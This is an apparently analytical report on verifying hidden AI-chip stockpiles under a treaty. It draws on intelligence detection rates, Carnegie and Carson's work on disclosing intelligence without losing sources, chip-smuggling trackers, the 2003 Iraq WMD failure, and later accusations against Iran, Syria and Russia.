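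| Assessments made in | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance after a positive assessment, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 78% | 72% | 1.1 | 21% |
| 1960–66 | 77% | 8% | 9.6 | 71% |

American analysts detected real interest in nuclear weapons about as often in the 1950s as in the 1960s, but in the 1950s they also suspected most of the countries that had no such interest, so their warnings were almost worthless. Miller attributes the fewer false alarms in the 1960s to learning from early mistakes. These rates concern countries' intentions rather than hidden buildings, and the same countries are counted repeatedly, so they would be a poor substitute for figures on chips. They do show that a service's false alarms deserve as much study as its successes.

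An export control office could start recording now, for every tip about diverted chips, how likely its analysts thought the tip was to be true and what investigators eventually found. These records would show how many tips are true, though not how many diversions go unreported. Most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

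Measuring detection rates would require tests. A friendly government could keep the locations of some real data centres from its own analysts, mix them with factories and warehouses that use similar amounts of electricity, and see which data centres the analysts identified. The test would need to be fairly large, because if analysts found six of ten data centres, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent. Finding thirty of fifty would narrow that range to between 45 and 74 per cent. Because the operators of ordinary data centres are not trying to hide them, the result would be an upper limit on how often the same analysts would find a cluster that a government had worked hard to conceal.

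## Disclosing intelligence without losing its sources

An intelligence service that is fairly sure it has found a hidden cluster still has to decide whom to tell. Publishing the freight clerk's report might force the state to correct its declaration, but it might also send the clerk to prison. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson give the fullest account of this choice in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), which examines it in nuclear safeguards, trade disputes, war crimes trials and foreign investment.

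### The theory

Carnegie and Carson call the gain from proving that another state broke the rules an "incrimination benefit". They call the harm done when others change their behaviour in response to what they learn an "adaptation cost". A government faces a disclosure dilemma only if it expects both. If an intelligence report would embarrass a friendly state, disclosing it brings no benefit, so the government keeps quiet. If the report is based on something anyone can see, such as an advertisement for a data centre, publishing it has no adaptation cost.

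Revealing a secret method sometimes does little harm. Carnegie and Carson point out that the target may lack the money or skill to adapt, may already know the method, or may be about to learn of it anyway. For example, a state that has built a 200-megawatt substation beside a disused factory can't easily move the substation underground after seeing a photograph of it.

Carnegie and Carson's remedy is a confidentiality system, the rules and equipment an international organisation uses to limit access to sensitive information. A government gives its evidence only to the organisation, whose experts check it against other sources and publish a conclusion without the details. The organisation needs secure storage, and it needs a reputation for unbiased technical judgement because other states have to believe its conclusion without seeing the evidence. Almost half of the international organisations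 in their data have some process of this kind.

The theory also covers company secrets, which matter more for chips than for plutonium because much of the evidence about chips consists of manufacturers' customer lists and sales records, which competitors would like to see. In a shipbuilding dispute with the European Union, South Korea refused to give details of its firms' costs, saying that rivals would benefit. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its firms or hiding a violation. A state that withheld its chips' serial numbers for commercial reasons would create the same doubt. If a verifying body could keep the numbers secret, the state would no longer have that reason to withhold them.

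Events in the former Yugoslavia show both halves of the theory. In the 1990s Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders had the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered. The United States withheld intelligence linking senior leaders to the killings, although it had helped set up the tribunal meant to try them. The tribunal then adopted procedures to protect confidential material, American officials shared some of their intelligence, and prosecutors indicted the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević. The sequence fits the theory, but the indictment came in May 1999, when NATO was bombing Yugoslavia. By then Washington had much more to gain from incriminating him, so the new procedures can't fully explain why it shared intelligence.

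### Evidence from the IAEA

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the theory on nuclear intelligence. They compiled new data on when governments gave intelligence to the IAEA and analysed every case of nuclear proliferation. Their replication data include documents from the CIA, the IAEA, the US National Archives and two private archives in Washington. They compared the years before and after the IAEA strengthened its protection of intelligence in the early 1990s, and concluded that the change led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

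Their summary gives the direction of both effects but not their size. The study can therefore support the claim that better protection helps, but it can't be used to forecast how many more reports a chip body would receive if it protected intelligence well. *Nuclear Proliferation*, the chapter on the subject in Carnegie and Carson's book (2020), reaches the same conclusion from the same kind of data, so it is not a second test.

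The main difficulty is that a comparison of before and after can't separate the effects of several changes that happened at the same time. Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, which gave governments a reason to share more intelligence and the agency a reason to protect what it received. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the old suspicion between members of the Board.

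In their book, Carnegie and Carson address the end of the Cold War as a rival explanation by comparing American sharing about allies with sharing about other states. The comparison helps because a general thaw should have increased sharing about both groups, whereas their theory predicts an increase mainly for states that Washington wanted to incriminate. But Washington also became more worried about countries such as Iraq, Iran and North Korea after 1991, and that worry alone could have produced the same pattern.

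The link to fewer suspected facilities is weaker still, partly because the agency began taking swipe samples in the same period. Argentina and Brazil accepted inspections of each other's plants in 1991, and South Africa had dismantled its weapons before it joined the NPT that year, all for reasons that had little to do with how the IAEA protected intelligence. The number of suspected facilities also falls when programmes get better at hiding. The study is reasonable evidence that governments are readier to share intelligence when they trust the agency to protect it, but only suggestive evidence that this protection deters cheating.

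### What each kind of source gives away

An insider in a smuggling ring is the easiest source to expose and has the most to lose. If six people knew the delivery address, publishing it leaves the organiser with six suspects. A careful organiser tells each of the six a slightly different date or quantity, so publishing one of those details identifies the informant. An intelligence service can protect the informant by waiting until sixty technicians have worked at the site, or by releasing only facts that many people know. Waiting is risky, because a cluster of 150,000 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in an afternoon.

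Disclosing an intercepted call puts the channel at risk. Smugglers who read the transcript change phones or send couriers, and the intelligence service loses everything else it was hearing on that line, including matters unrelated to chips. Evidence that could have come from several sources reveals less about how it was obtained. The encrypted messages in the Super Micro case could, on their face, have come from a seized phone, a cooperative participant or an interception, so another smuggler who reads them doesn't know which precaution to take.

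Photographs are usually the least damaging evidence to disclose. They show which site a government was watching, on what date and how sharply, and the state being watched may respond by moving the servers or hiding the cooling equipment of its next cluster. But it is widely known that satellites can photograph a substation, and releasing a picture doesn't expose an informant to prison. A government can also buy a commercial picture of the same site and publish that instead. It has no such substitute for an unusually sharp heat image, which would show rivals how good its sensors are.

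Publishing a payment record exposes some sources more than others. American prosecutors could describe the transfers of more than $50 million in Operation Gatekeeper because smugglers already know that American banks must obey American courts. If an intelligence service published a transfer between two Chinese banks, it would reveal that it had access to one of them. Perhaps a few dozen employees could have seen the entry, and the bank would investigate them first. The buyers would switch to another bank or pay through shell companies.

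A tracker in a shipment is no longer secret once somebody finds it. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought might end up in China. The report, carried in The Nation (Thailand)'s *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), relied on two people with direct knowledge of the tactic and five others in the AI server trade. Investigators have used trackers for decades on goods such as aircraft parts, but their use on chips is relatively new, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up* (2025).

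Two people described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers containing Nvidia chips, with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and even inside the servers. Smugglers repack their goods, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did, so only a tracker inside the server is likely to reach the data centre. It would then have to transmit from inside a metal rack, and a technician who opened the server could find it.

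Some resellers knew about the tactic before Reuters reported it. Another source had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers. By Carnegie and Carson's reasoning, the report therefore harmed the investigators less than it might seem, because the more careful smugglers had already adapted. It probably alerted the careless ones. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities used trackers, so outsiders cannot tell how many investigations the report damaged.

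An exporting government that showed tracker data in a treaty dispute would also be admitting that it had tampered with goods sold under a company's name, and honest buyers would wonder whether their own servers contained trackers. Nvidia said that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products, and Dell said it was unaware of any government initiative to put them in its shipments. A treaty could avoid the problem by requiring trackers that all parties know about, but smugglers would then know what to remove.

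### Cuba, Pakistan and Syria

In October 1962 President Kennedy published photographs, taken by U-2 spy planes, of Soviet missiles in Cuba. They showed that Moscow had broken its pledge not to put offensive weapons in the Americas, and they won him support at home and abroad. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Two years earlier, according to Carnegie and Carson's Good Authority article *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, President Eisenhower had U-2 photographs showing that the Soviet Union did not lead in missiles, but he kept them secret and let public anxiety about a "missile gap" continue.

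In March 1963 the CIA assessed the damage from Kennedy's decision to disclose intelligence. On 13 March its Office of National Estimates wrote that, after so many revelations, "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". Sixteen days later the agency's director circulated an assessment that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. The Soviet Union already knew about the U-2, having shot one down in 1960, but the CIA regretted how much had come out about its work, from collecting the pictures to analysing them and advising the president.

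These memos are strong evidence of what American officials feared but weaker evidence of what Moscow did. The CIA also had an interest in discouraging presidents from publishing its work. Even if the CIA was right about the damage from publication, nuclear missiles close to Florida justified accepting it. Few incomplete chip declarations would be as urgent, so governments would more often keep their intelligence secret, as Eisenhower did.

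The Pakistani case is harder to interpret. In 1978 the United States found clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Officials recognised that publicity would help other countries stop or punish Pakistan, but they withheld what they knew. Carnegie and Carson's book presents this as a disclosure dilemma. Yet their earlier *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2014), which sets out a separate theory, lists Pakistan's programme among those that Washington obscured because it doubted that publicity would stop them and feared that other countries would arm in response.

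Both motives could have influenced the decision, and the decision alone can't show which mattered more. A vault at the IAEA might not have changed the outcome. Pakistan had not joined the NPT, so the agency had no duty to check that Pakistan had declared all its material. A chip body would have the same problem with a state outside its treaty, even if several intelligence services had excellent evidence against that state.

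Neither Israel nor the United States gave the IAEA its evidence on the Syrian reactor at Dair Alzour before Israel bombed the building in September 2007. The agency had by then been accepting intelligence for more than fifteen years, and Syria, unlike Pakistan, belonged to the NPT. The United States briefed the agency only in April 2008. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's Director General, criticised both the bombing and the delay. President George W. Bush said that earlier disclosure might have increased the risk of a wider confrontation in the Middle East.

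The agency lost evidence because of the delay. Syria cleared the site and put up a new building before inspectors arrived in June 2008. The inspectors still found traces of uranium, but the agency needed almost three more years to reach its finding. If they had gone in before the bombing, they could have looked inside the original building.

Syria therefore shows the limits of storing intelligence securely. The agency had confidentiality rules and the benefit of incriminating Syria was large, but governments with intelligence still withheld it. Israel evidently preferred destroying the reactor to waiting for inspectors whom Syria might refuse. A government that finds a hidden cluster could likewise sabotage it without telling the verifying body. Secure storage would not prevent that, but a quick and reliable right to inspect might.

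### Telling less, or telling fewer people

An intelligence service reveals least if it gives the verifying body the address of a site without saying why, and inspectors then go there under the body's own powers. Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that inspectors and intelligence agencies complement each other in this way, because agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating and inspectors have the legitimacy to check them on site. If the inspectors find the servers, the service does not need to disclose its original report.

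An address alone is almost never persuasive until then. The body can't tell whether it comes from a clerk who saw the servers or an analyst with a hunch, so it doesn't know how much the report should raise its estimate. If it has only twenty such visits a year, it may well use them elsewhere. The accused state can also object that the body is searching without good grounds. The body could protect the clerk by visiting the suspected factory and nineteen others in the same month, but the treaty would have to allow the visits and the other owners would have to accept them.

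A sanitised summary gives the conclusion and some context but leaves out the source. American agencies write "tearlines", the portions of a report approved for disclosure, and have used them to share warnings about terrorism, according to the National Intelligence University (2024). This form suits a warning to evacuate a building, because the recipient can act without proof, but it works less well for an accusation against a state. Carnegie and Carson argue that the missing details are often the ones a recipient would need to check the claim, and that the supplier usually has a stake in the outcome, so a sensible recipient suspects manipulation.

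In 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency accused Russia of nuclear tests but released no evidence, and Russia's foreign ministry called the claim "absolutely groundless". Early in 2022 American and British officials published conclusions about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine, also without their sources. More people believed these conclusions after the invasion began. Claims about hidden chips would rarely be confirmed this way, since a cluster can run for years without any public event showing that it exists.

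Showing some of the evidence may not convince people either. In 2019 the US military released a video that appeared to show an Iranian vessel removing an unexploded mine from a tanker, and even US allies questioned it. A picture of a substation beside a factory would be just as easy to dispute.

Private briefings let a government show the evidence itself, but only to audiences it trusts. Carnegie and Carson give the example of a vote on the IAEA's Board. Washington might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence, but it would also need the votes of countries such as Ghana and Estonia. In 1993 the agency was able to show satellite pictures to the whole Board, including Libya, because the pictures were fairly safe to share. Evidence that identified an informant, such as a clerk, would not have been shown there.

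Even friendly governments can be hard to brief. Byman (2025), in an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, writes that some partners fear the United States will use intelligence to manipulate their decisions, and that others would suffer politically if the relationship became public. American agencies also tend to mark material as closed to foreigners even when it reveals nothing very sensitive. A government may therefore vote against an inspection because the evidence was not cleared in time for it to see.

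Putting intelligence in an international body's confidential vault, like the IAEA's, preserves more of its value as evidence because the body's experts can see the details. When the body publishes a conclusion based on several kinds of evidence, the accused state finds it harder to work out which one came from an informant. But other governments have to trust the conclusion without seeing the details.

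Leaks are the other weakness. Carnegie and Carson's interviews suggest that they are rare in the organisations they studied, partly because governments deal with a few vetted people. But one official admitted that members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. He still thought the system worthwhile because it kept out everyone else. That is reassuring if the accused is a state like Syria, but in a chip treaty the state with the most to hide might be China or the United States, which are among the few that could break in. A body checking chip declarations might do better to receive its most sensitive reports orally and keep no electronic copy.

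The most persuasive way to disclose intelligence without exposing its source is to find the same fact in open sources. Any government can check a loan filing that contains a rack's serial number, like the one Bloomberg traced in Shanghai, without putting an informant in danger. A service with a secret report knows where to look, so it can search local permits, job advertisements and satellite archives around one factory instead of a whole country. The search may find nothing, particularly if a government built the cluster for itself. It may also find something that looks suspicious only because the searcher already suspects it. And if an official announces a discovery at one obscure address among thousands, the state that made the declaration may still guess that someone leaked the information.

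### An invented example

Suppose the government that holds the clerk's report places a value V on getting the accused state to correct its declaration. The clerk is worth 0.9V to the government, because he could expose later shipments. Publishing his report raises the chance of a correction by 40 percentage points but carries a 70 per cent chance of losing him. Telling the verifying body in confidence raises the chance of a correction by only 25 points, because the body can show other states less, but the chance of losing him is 10 per cent.

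| Choice | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish | 0.40 × V = 0.40V | 0.70 × 0.9V = 0.63V | −0.23V |
| Tell the body in confidence | 0.25 × V = 0.25V | 0.10 × 0.9V = 0.09V | +0.16V |

The government would disclose the report only through a vault that keeps it confidential, even though publishing it would be more likely to get the declaration corrected. This is a numerical example of Carnegie and Carson's argument.

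The best choice depends on the value of the source. If the clerk is about to retire and is worth less than 0.25V, publishing is best. Between 0.25V and 2.5V, the vault is best. Above 2.5V, as might be the case for an interception covering a whole ministry, even a 10 per cent risk is too much and silence is best. A verifying body is therefore least likely to receive intelligence from a service's most valuable sources.

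The vault also has to be fairly secure. In the clerk's case, sharing is worthwhile only if the risk of losing him is below about 28 per cent. If officials thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the accused state would break into the body's computers and identify him, the net result would be −0.11V and they would not share. All these numbers are guesses, and a service would have trouble putting a value on an informant at all. It would also tend to overstate that value, because it bears the loss of the source while everybody benefits from a corrected declaration.

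### Other reasons for silence

Governments sometimes withhold intelligence even when no source is at risk. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations can weaken a treaty in two ways. States that learn many others are cheating expect less disgrace if they cheat too. States that learn a rival has gained a dangerous advantage may break the rules to defend themselves. A government that wants the treaty to survive may therefore keep a violation secret, particularly if it doubts that pressure would reverse the violation.

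In their 2014 presentation they apply the argument to thirteen nuclear programmes that American intelligence knew about. American officials publicised violations when they expected the state to give way, as with Taiwan and South Korea, or when they saw little risk that others would react, as with Brazil. They obscured the programmes of Israel, India and Pakistan. National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger wrote of Israel that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". The cases illustrate the argument more than they test it, because there are few of them and the researchers had to judge afterwards what officials expected. Kissinger's remark is still direct evidence that the motive existed.

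Similar fears could arise over chips. If Washington found 150,000 undeclared H100-equivalents in China and doubted that Beijing would give them up, announcing the discovery might mainly persuade other governments to build hidden clusters of their own. American AI companies would demand an exemption from the limits. Keeping quiet might preserve the treaty for a few years. Carnegie and Carson warn that widespread concealment can also undermine confidence in enforcement, and the damage would be worse if the secret leaked.

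Friendship between governments can also affect which intelligence they share. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country does, which has led the agency to look harder at states such as Iran than at American allies such as Pakistan, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book. Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates or Japan might likewise receive less scrutiny under a chip treaty. Outsiders could not measure this bias, because they would see only the reports that a government chose to share.

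Hearing nothing is less reassuring when a government shares intelligence selectively. In the earlier calculation, hearing nothing lowered the chance of a hidden stock from 20 to 10 per cent. If the government passes on only half of its service's reports, true and false alike, the verifying body will hear of 30 per cent of the real stocks, and hearing nothing will lower the chance only to about 16 per cent. If the government would never accuse a particular state, hearing nothing about that state doesn't lower the chance at all.

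## The 2003 Iraq failure and the credibility of later accusations

A government that accuses another of hiding chips will ask other states to believe evidence that they mostly cannot see, so those states will consider its record. The worst failure in the American record dates from 2002 and 2003, when Washington claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, largely based on that claim, and found no such programmes. The Robb-Silberman Commission (2005), which President Bush set up to examine the failure, told him that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments.

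### How the case was put together

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. UN and IAEA inspectors destroyed large quantities of weapons and equipment before they left in December 1998. In 2002, most of what American analysts knew about Iraq's weapons was more than ten years old.

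That September, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by all the American intelligence agencies. These usually take three to six months. The agencies finished this one in under three weeks, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). They borrowed text from earlier papers and skipped the usual review by outside experts. Two of the participating agencies disagreed with a central piece of the evidence, but an official who helped to oversee the work told the committee that outside experts would have been an "amen chorus" because nobody held a different view.

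The estimate's main conclusions were that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including perhaps 500 tonnes of chemical agent, that it had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons, and that it could build a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade.

The nuclear conclusion depended mainly on aluminium tubes. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength tubes, which might serve as the spinning parts of gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The CIA concluded on 10 April 2001 that the tubes had little other use. The next day the Department of Energy, which employs America's centrifuge specialists, judged that they were more likely meant for conventional weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau also rejected the CIA's view.

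The Robb-Silberman Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq points out that the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. CIA analysts dismissed Iraq's explanation as a "cover story". They also found it suspicious that Iraq was buying through other countries. But sanctions barred Iraq from importing any military goods, so it would have had to disguise purchases of rocket parts too, as the Senate committee noted.

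The uranium story came from a foreign intelligence service, which reported that Niger planned to sell Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a semi-processed uranium ore. The State Department's intelligence bureau called this "highly dubious". Iraq already had about 550 tonnes of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA inspected every year. The agencies mentioned the Niger report in the estimate but did not rely on it. Bush nonetheless said in his January 2003 State of the Union address that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa.

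The IAEA waited months for the documents behind the allegation that Iraq had tried to import uranium from Niger. Robert Kelley, then deputy for analysis on the agency's Iraq team, recalls in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* that the team's leader needed only hours to show that they were crude forgeries. The agency compared them with the Niger government's correspondence, according to VOA's *ElBaradei Dismisses Allegations Iraq Tried to Import Uranium from Niger* (2003). One letter bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before the letter's date.

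Almost everything the agencies believed about mobile laboratories came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed on his reports, though they had doubts about him. American agencies never had direct access to him. The commission found that CIA analysts gave his stories too much weight because they fitted what the analysts already believed. In 2011 he admitted that he had invented the stories.

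The agencies also used a report from another source they already knew was a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated the report and failed to withdraw it, so it went into the estimate.

On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the Security Council as "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". He had tried to remove weak claims, and he left out the Niger claim. He kept the mobile laboratories because nobody told him that serious doubts about Curveball had emerged since the estimate. He also kept the tubes, although he acknowledged that experts disagreed about them. The speech also included the known fabricator's claims, almost a year after the agencies had officially discredited him.

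### What the inspectors were finding

Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 under Security Council resolution 1441. Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, the UN body responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA handled nuclear matters.

By 14 February, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice. It had found no banned chemical or biological weapons except a few empty chemical warheads. It had tested three-quarters of its 300 or so samples in its laboratory, and the results agreed with Iraq's declarations. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, also questioned one of Powell's pictures. Analysts thought trucks at a munitions depot were there for chemical decontamination before an inspection. Blix said the two images were taken weeks apart and the movement could just as easily have been routine.

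Inspectors found one serious violation. Iraq had declared a missile, the Al Samoud 2, that flew up to 183 kilometres in tests, and a panel of experts concluded unanimously that it broke the 150-kilometre limit. Missiles were the one subject that the American estimate got about right.

The IAEA's conclusions were firmer. On 7 March its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that three months of intrusive inspections had produced no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme. According to the United Nations record, he also had no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990 or to import tubes for centrifuges. Kelley writes that Iraq had let his team examine its rocket programme, from purchase records to stockpiles. The team concluded that Iraq was copying an Italian rocket, the Medusa, which used identical tubes.

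Blix also used the agencies' tips, and one led inspectors to a private home that held documents on uranium enrichment. But the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that he later said many of the CIA's tips "did not really square". These repeated failures should have lowered Washington's confidence in the sources. Kelley says that the inspectors' findings seldom reached American policymakers, and that a contact at the US mission in Vienna advised him to stop trying to get them through. He has an obvious interest in defending his team, but American searchers later confirmed what the team had said about the nuclear programme.

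Blix could not offer the same certainty about chemical and biological weapons. Small stocks of either are easier to hide than a centrifuge plant, and he told the Council that his inspectors did not know "every cave and corner" of Iraq. Governments that wanted a guarantee could fairly say he had not given one.

### A declaration that could not pass

Resolution 1441 also required Iraq to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete" declaration of its weapons programmes. On 7 December 2002 Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages. It maintained that it had no such weapons and had made none since the inspectors left.

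Twelve days later Powell called the gaps in the declaration "another material breach" of Iraq's obligations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*. The CIA had by then reviewed the text and made only two points on the nuclear programme: Iraq had not acknowledged buying tubes that the CIA thought suitable for enrichment, and it had not acknowledged seeking uranium from Niger.

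The CIA marked Iraq's declaration as incomplete on two points, the aluminium tubes and Niger, but Iraq had nothing to declare on either. *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq* (Blix, 2002) mentions that the declaration did cover a rocket made from 81-millimetre aluminium tubes. The CIA's review went to the President under the title "U.S. analysis" without the dissenting views of the Departments of Energy and State. An Energy analyst predicted by e-mail that the administration would "ultimately look foolish" over the tubes and Niger.

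A false report about chips could put an honest state in the same position. If an intelligence service wrongly believed that 150,000 H100-equivalents were in a disused factory, the state's true declaration would appear to omit them, and the state could add them only by lying. A longer declaration would not help, and a denial would look like concealment.

Most of the other objections to Iraq's declaration came from old accounts that did not balance. The clearest example concerned chemical bombs from the war with Iran. Iraq had declared that it used up 19,500, but an Iraqi air force document put the number dropped between 1983 and 1988 at 13,000. If the document was right, 6,500 bombs, a third of the declared total, might be left over. Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, estimated that they would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

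Blix described the bombs as "unaccounted for". In February he warned the Council not to jump to the conclusion that the missing agent existed, though he did not exclude the possibility. He had said in December that most of the questions remained open because Iraq lacked evidence to support its account, and only a few because other information contradicted it.

American officials were less careful. On the day of Blix's February briefing, a spokesman said that "unaccounted for" anthrax and nerve agents were a reason to worry that Saddam Hussein possessed weapons, according to the White House (2003). A White House paper on the declaration listed 550 mustard gas shells, 400 bombs that could carry germs and almost 30,000 empty munitions, and described how many people their contents could kill.

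Much of the gap had a relatively innocent cause. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in the summer of 1991 without inspectors present and had kept few records. In 2003, UN experts doubted that anyone could still measure the chemicals poured into the ground twelve years earlier. Iraq gave the names of 83 people who had taken part in the chemical destruction, but only five weeks before the invasion.

Iraq was still responsible for much of the suspicion. It had lied to inspectors for years, and the resolutions required it to prove its case. Its declaration left out a table showing imports of 650 kilograms of bacterial growth medium, and somebody had renumbered the pages. The declaration was also incomplete, since American troops later found roughly 5,000 old chemical munitions around the country, mostly corroded and left over from before 1991. Blix was therefore right to refuse to certify it. Washington's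 mistake was to treat Iraq's failure to show that it had destroyed these weapons as proof that it still had them.

Analysts of chip declarations will face the same temptation. If, as in the earlier example, manufacturers' records show 150,000 H100-equivalents more than a state declares, the missing chips could be in a hidden cluster. But owners might also have scrapped faulty chips without recording it, resold chips abroad, or counted them under another name. The more often honest states have similar gaps, the weaker this one is as evidence of concealment.

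The earlier starting estimate was a 20 per cent chance that the state is hiding 150,000 chips. This example assumes that the records would show a gap in 80 per cent of cases in which a state was hiding them. If bad bookkeeping caused such a gap in 40 per cent of honest states, finding one would raise the chance to only 33 per cent. If it did so in 5 per cent, finding one would raise the chance to 80 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a treaty should make owners record the serial number of every chip they scrap and keep the chip until an inspector has seen it. Good scrapping records would make honest gaps rare, so an unexplained gap would be strong evidence of hidden chips.

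### What went wrong, according to the inquiries

The American inquiries agreed on most of the causes of the failure. In 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they found a programme much larger than anyone had suspected, and they were determined not to miss one again. The Robb-Silberman Commission considered it reasonable to suspect Iraq, given its history, but found that the suspicion had become a presumption. Analysts then demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of successful deception.

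The Senate committee added that the agencies had presented their judgements as facts. When the agencies admitted gaps in their knowledge, they often implied that Iraq's programmes were even bigger than estimated, and rarely that the programmes might be dormant.

In Britain, Lord Butler's review reported in July 2004 that later checks had thrown doubt on a high proportion of the human sources, and that the judgments in the government's public dossier had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence. The dossier claimed that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Butler's team said this claim should not have appeared without an explanation of what kind of weapons it meant. The claim had already caused a public row. In May 2003, a BBC reporter alleged that Tony Blair's communications director had inserted it against the wishes of the intelligence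 services, according to the Acronym Institute's *Search For WMD In Iraq Fuels Crisis Of Credibility Over Pre-War Claims* (2003).

Neither the Senate committee nor the commission found evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that this is hard to believe, because the Vice President visited the CIA repeatedly and political appointees at the Pentagon set up their own intelligence operation. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, an academic chapter on Iraq's nuclear disarmament, traces the problem back to 1991 and points out that neither inquiry examined how politicians used the intelligence.

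Analysts' statements to an official inquiry that nobody influenced them are weak evidence. But the CIA had settled on its view of the tubes by April 2001, well before the administration began its public campaign for war, so pressure in 2002 can't be the whole explanation. A chip agreement would need safeguards against analysts' own errors and against political pressure, since a government that wanted to leave the agreement would welcome evidence of cheating.

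### Iran, 2007

People often say that the 2003 Iraq failure damaged the credibility of later accusers. Testing this claim requires separating people who disbelieved an accusation from people who believed it but disliked the proposed response. Only the first group is evidence of lost credibility, and only if its members doubted the accusation because of Iraq.

The first major test was unusual because American analysts softened an accusation. According to the Arms Control Association, the Robb-Silberman Commission had acknowledged in 2005 that intelligence on Iran was not much better than it had been on Iraq. That year the agencies still had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In a December 2007 estimate, they judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, but they had only moderate confidence that it had not restarted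 by mid-2007. Their definition of the programme excluded Iran's declared enrichment of uranium.

The main doubters were Israel and American conservatives. Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, said that Iran had probably resumed the work. The doubters cited Iraq as a reason to think that the analysts had become too timid. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had wondered whether the agencies were trying so hard not to repeat their mistake that they underestimated Iran. Defenders of the estimate thought it more reliable because the agencies had re-examined their sources after Iraq. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the estimate, had been a senior official in the State Department bureau that dissented in 2002.

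The estimate made it harder to argue for military action, but the Security Council still imposed further sanctions on Iran in March 2008, with no votes against. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and that some activities continued afterwards, but it found no credible sign of any after 2009. This broadly supported the American judgment. Some critics never accepted that judgment, partly because they thought enrichment mattered more than weapon design.

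### Syria, 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. On 29 August, the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against a motion that could have led to military action.

Members cited Iraq throughout the debate. Prime Minister David Cameron said that "the well of public opinion was well and truly poisoned by the Iraq episode". He published the committee's judgment and admitted there was no complete certainty, which was more candid than Blair's government had been. The opposition leader, Ed Miliband, wanted to wait for the UN inspectors, who were then in Damascus, and said that evidence should come before the decision.

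Still, the vote is weak evidence that people disbelieved the accusation. Many members asked what missile strikes would achieve, whether they would be legal and whether Britain would be drawn into a civil war. Some of the thirty Conservatives who voted against their own government accepted that Syria was guilty. Similarly, CNN and the polling firm ORC found in early September that about eight in ten Americans thought the Syrian government had used chemical weapons, yet most opposed air strikes.

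The UN inspectors reported on 16 September that they had found clear and convincing evidence of sarin. They had no mandate to say who had used it, though their description of the rockets pointed towards the government. By then Syria had agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its stockpile. The threat of force and Russian mediation contributed more to that agreement than any change of mind about the evidence.

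### Russia's 9M729 missile, 2014 to 2018

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing one. It did not publicly identify the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. Russia denied the charge and later said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres.

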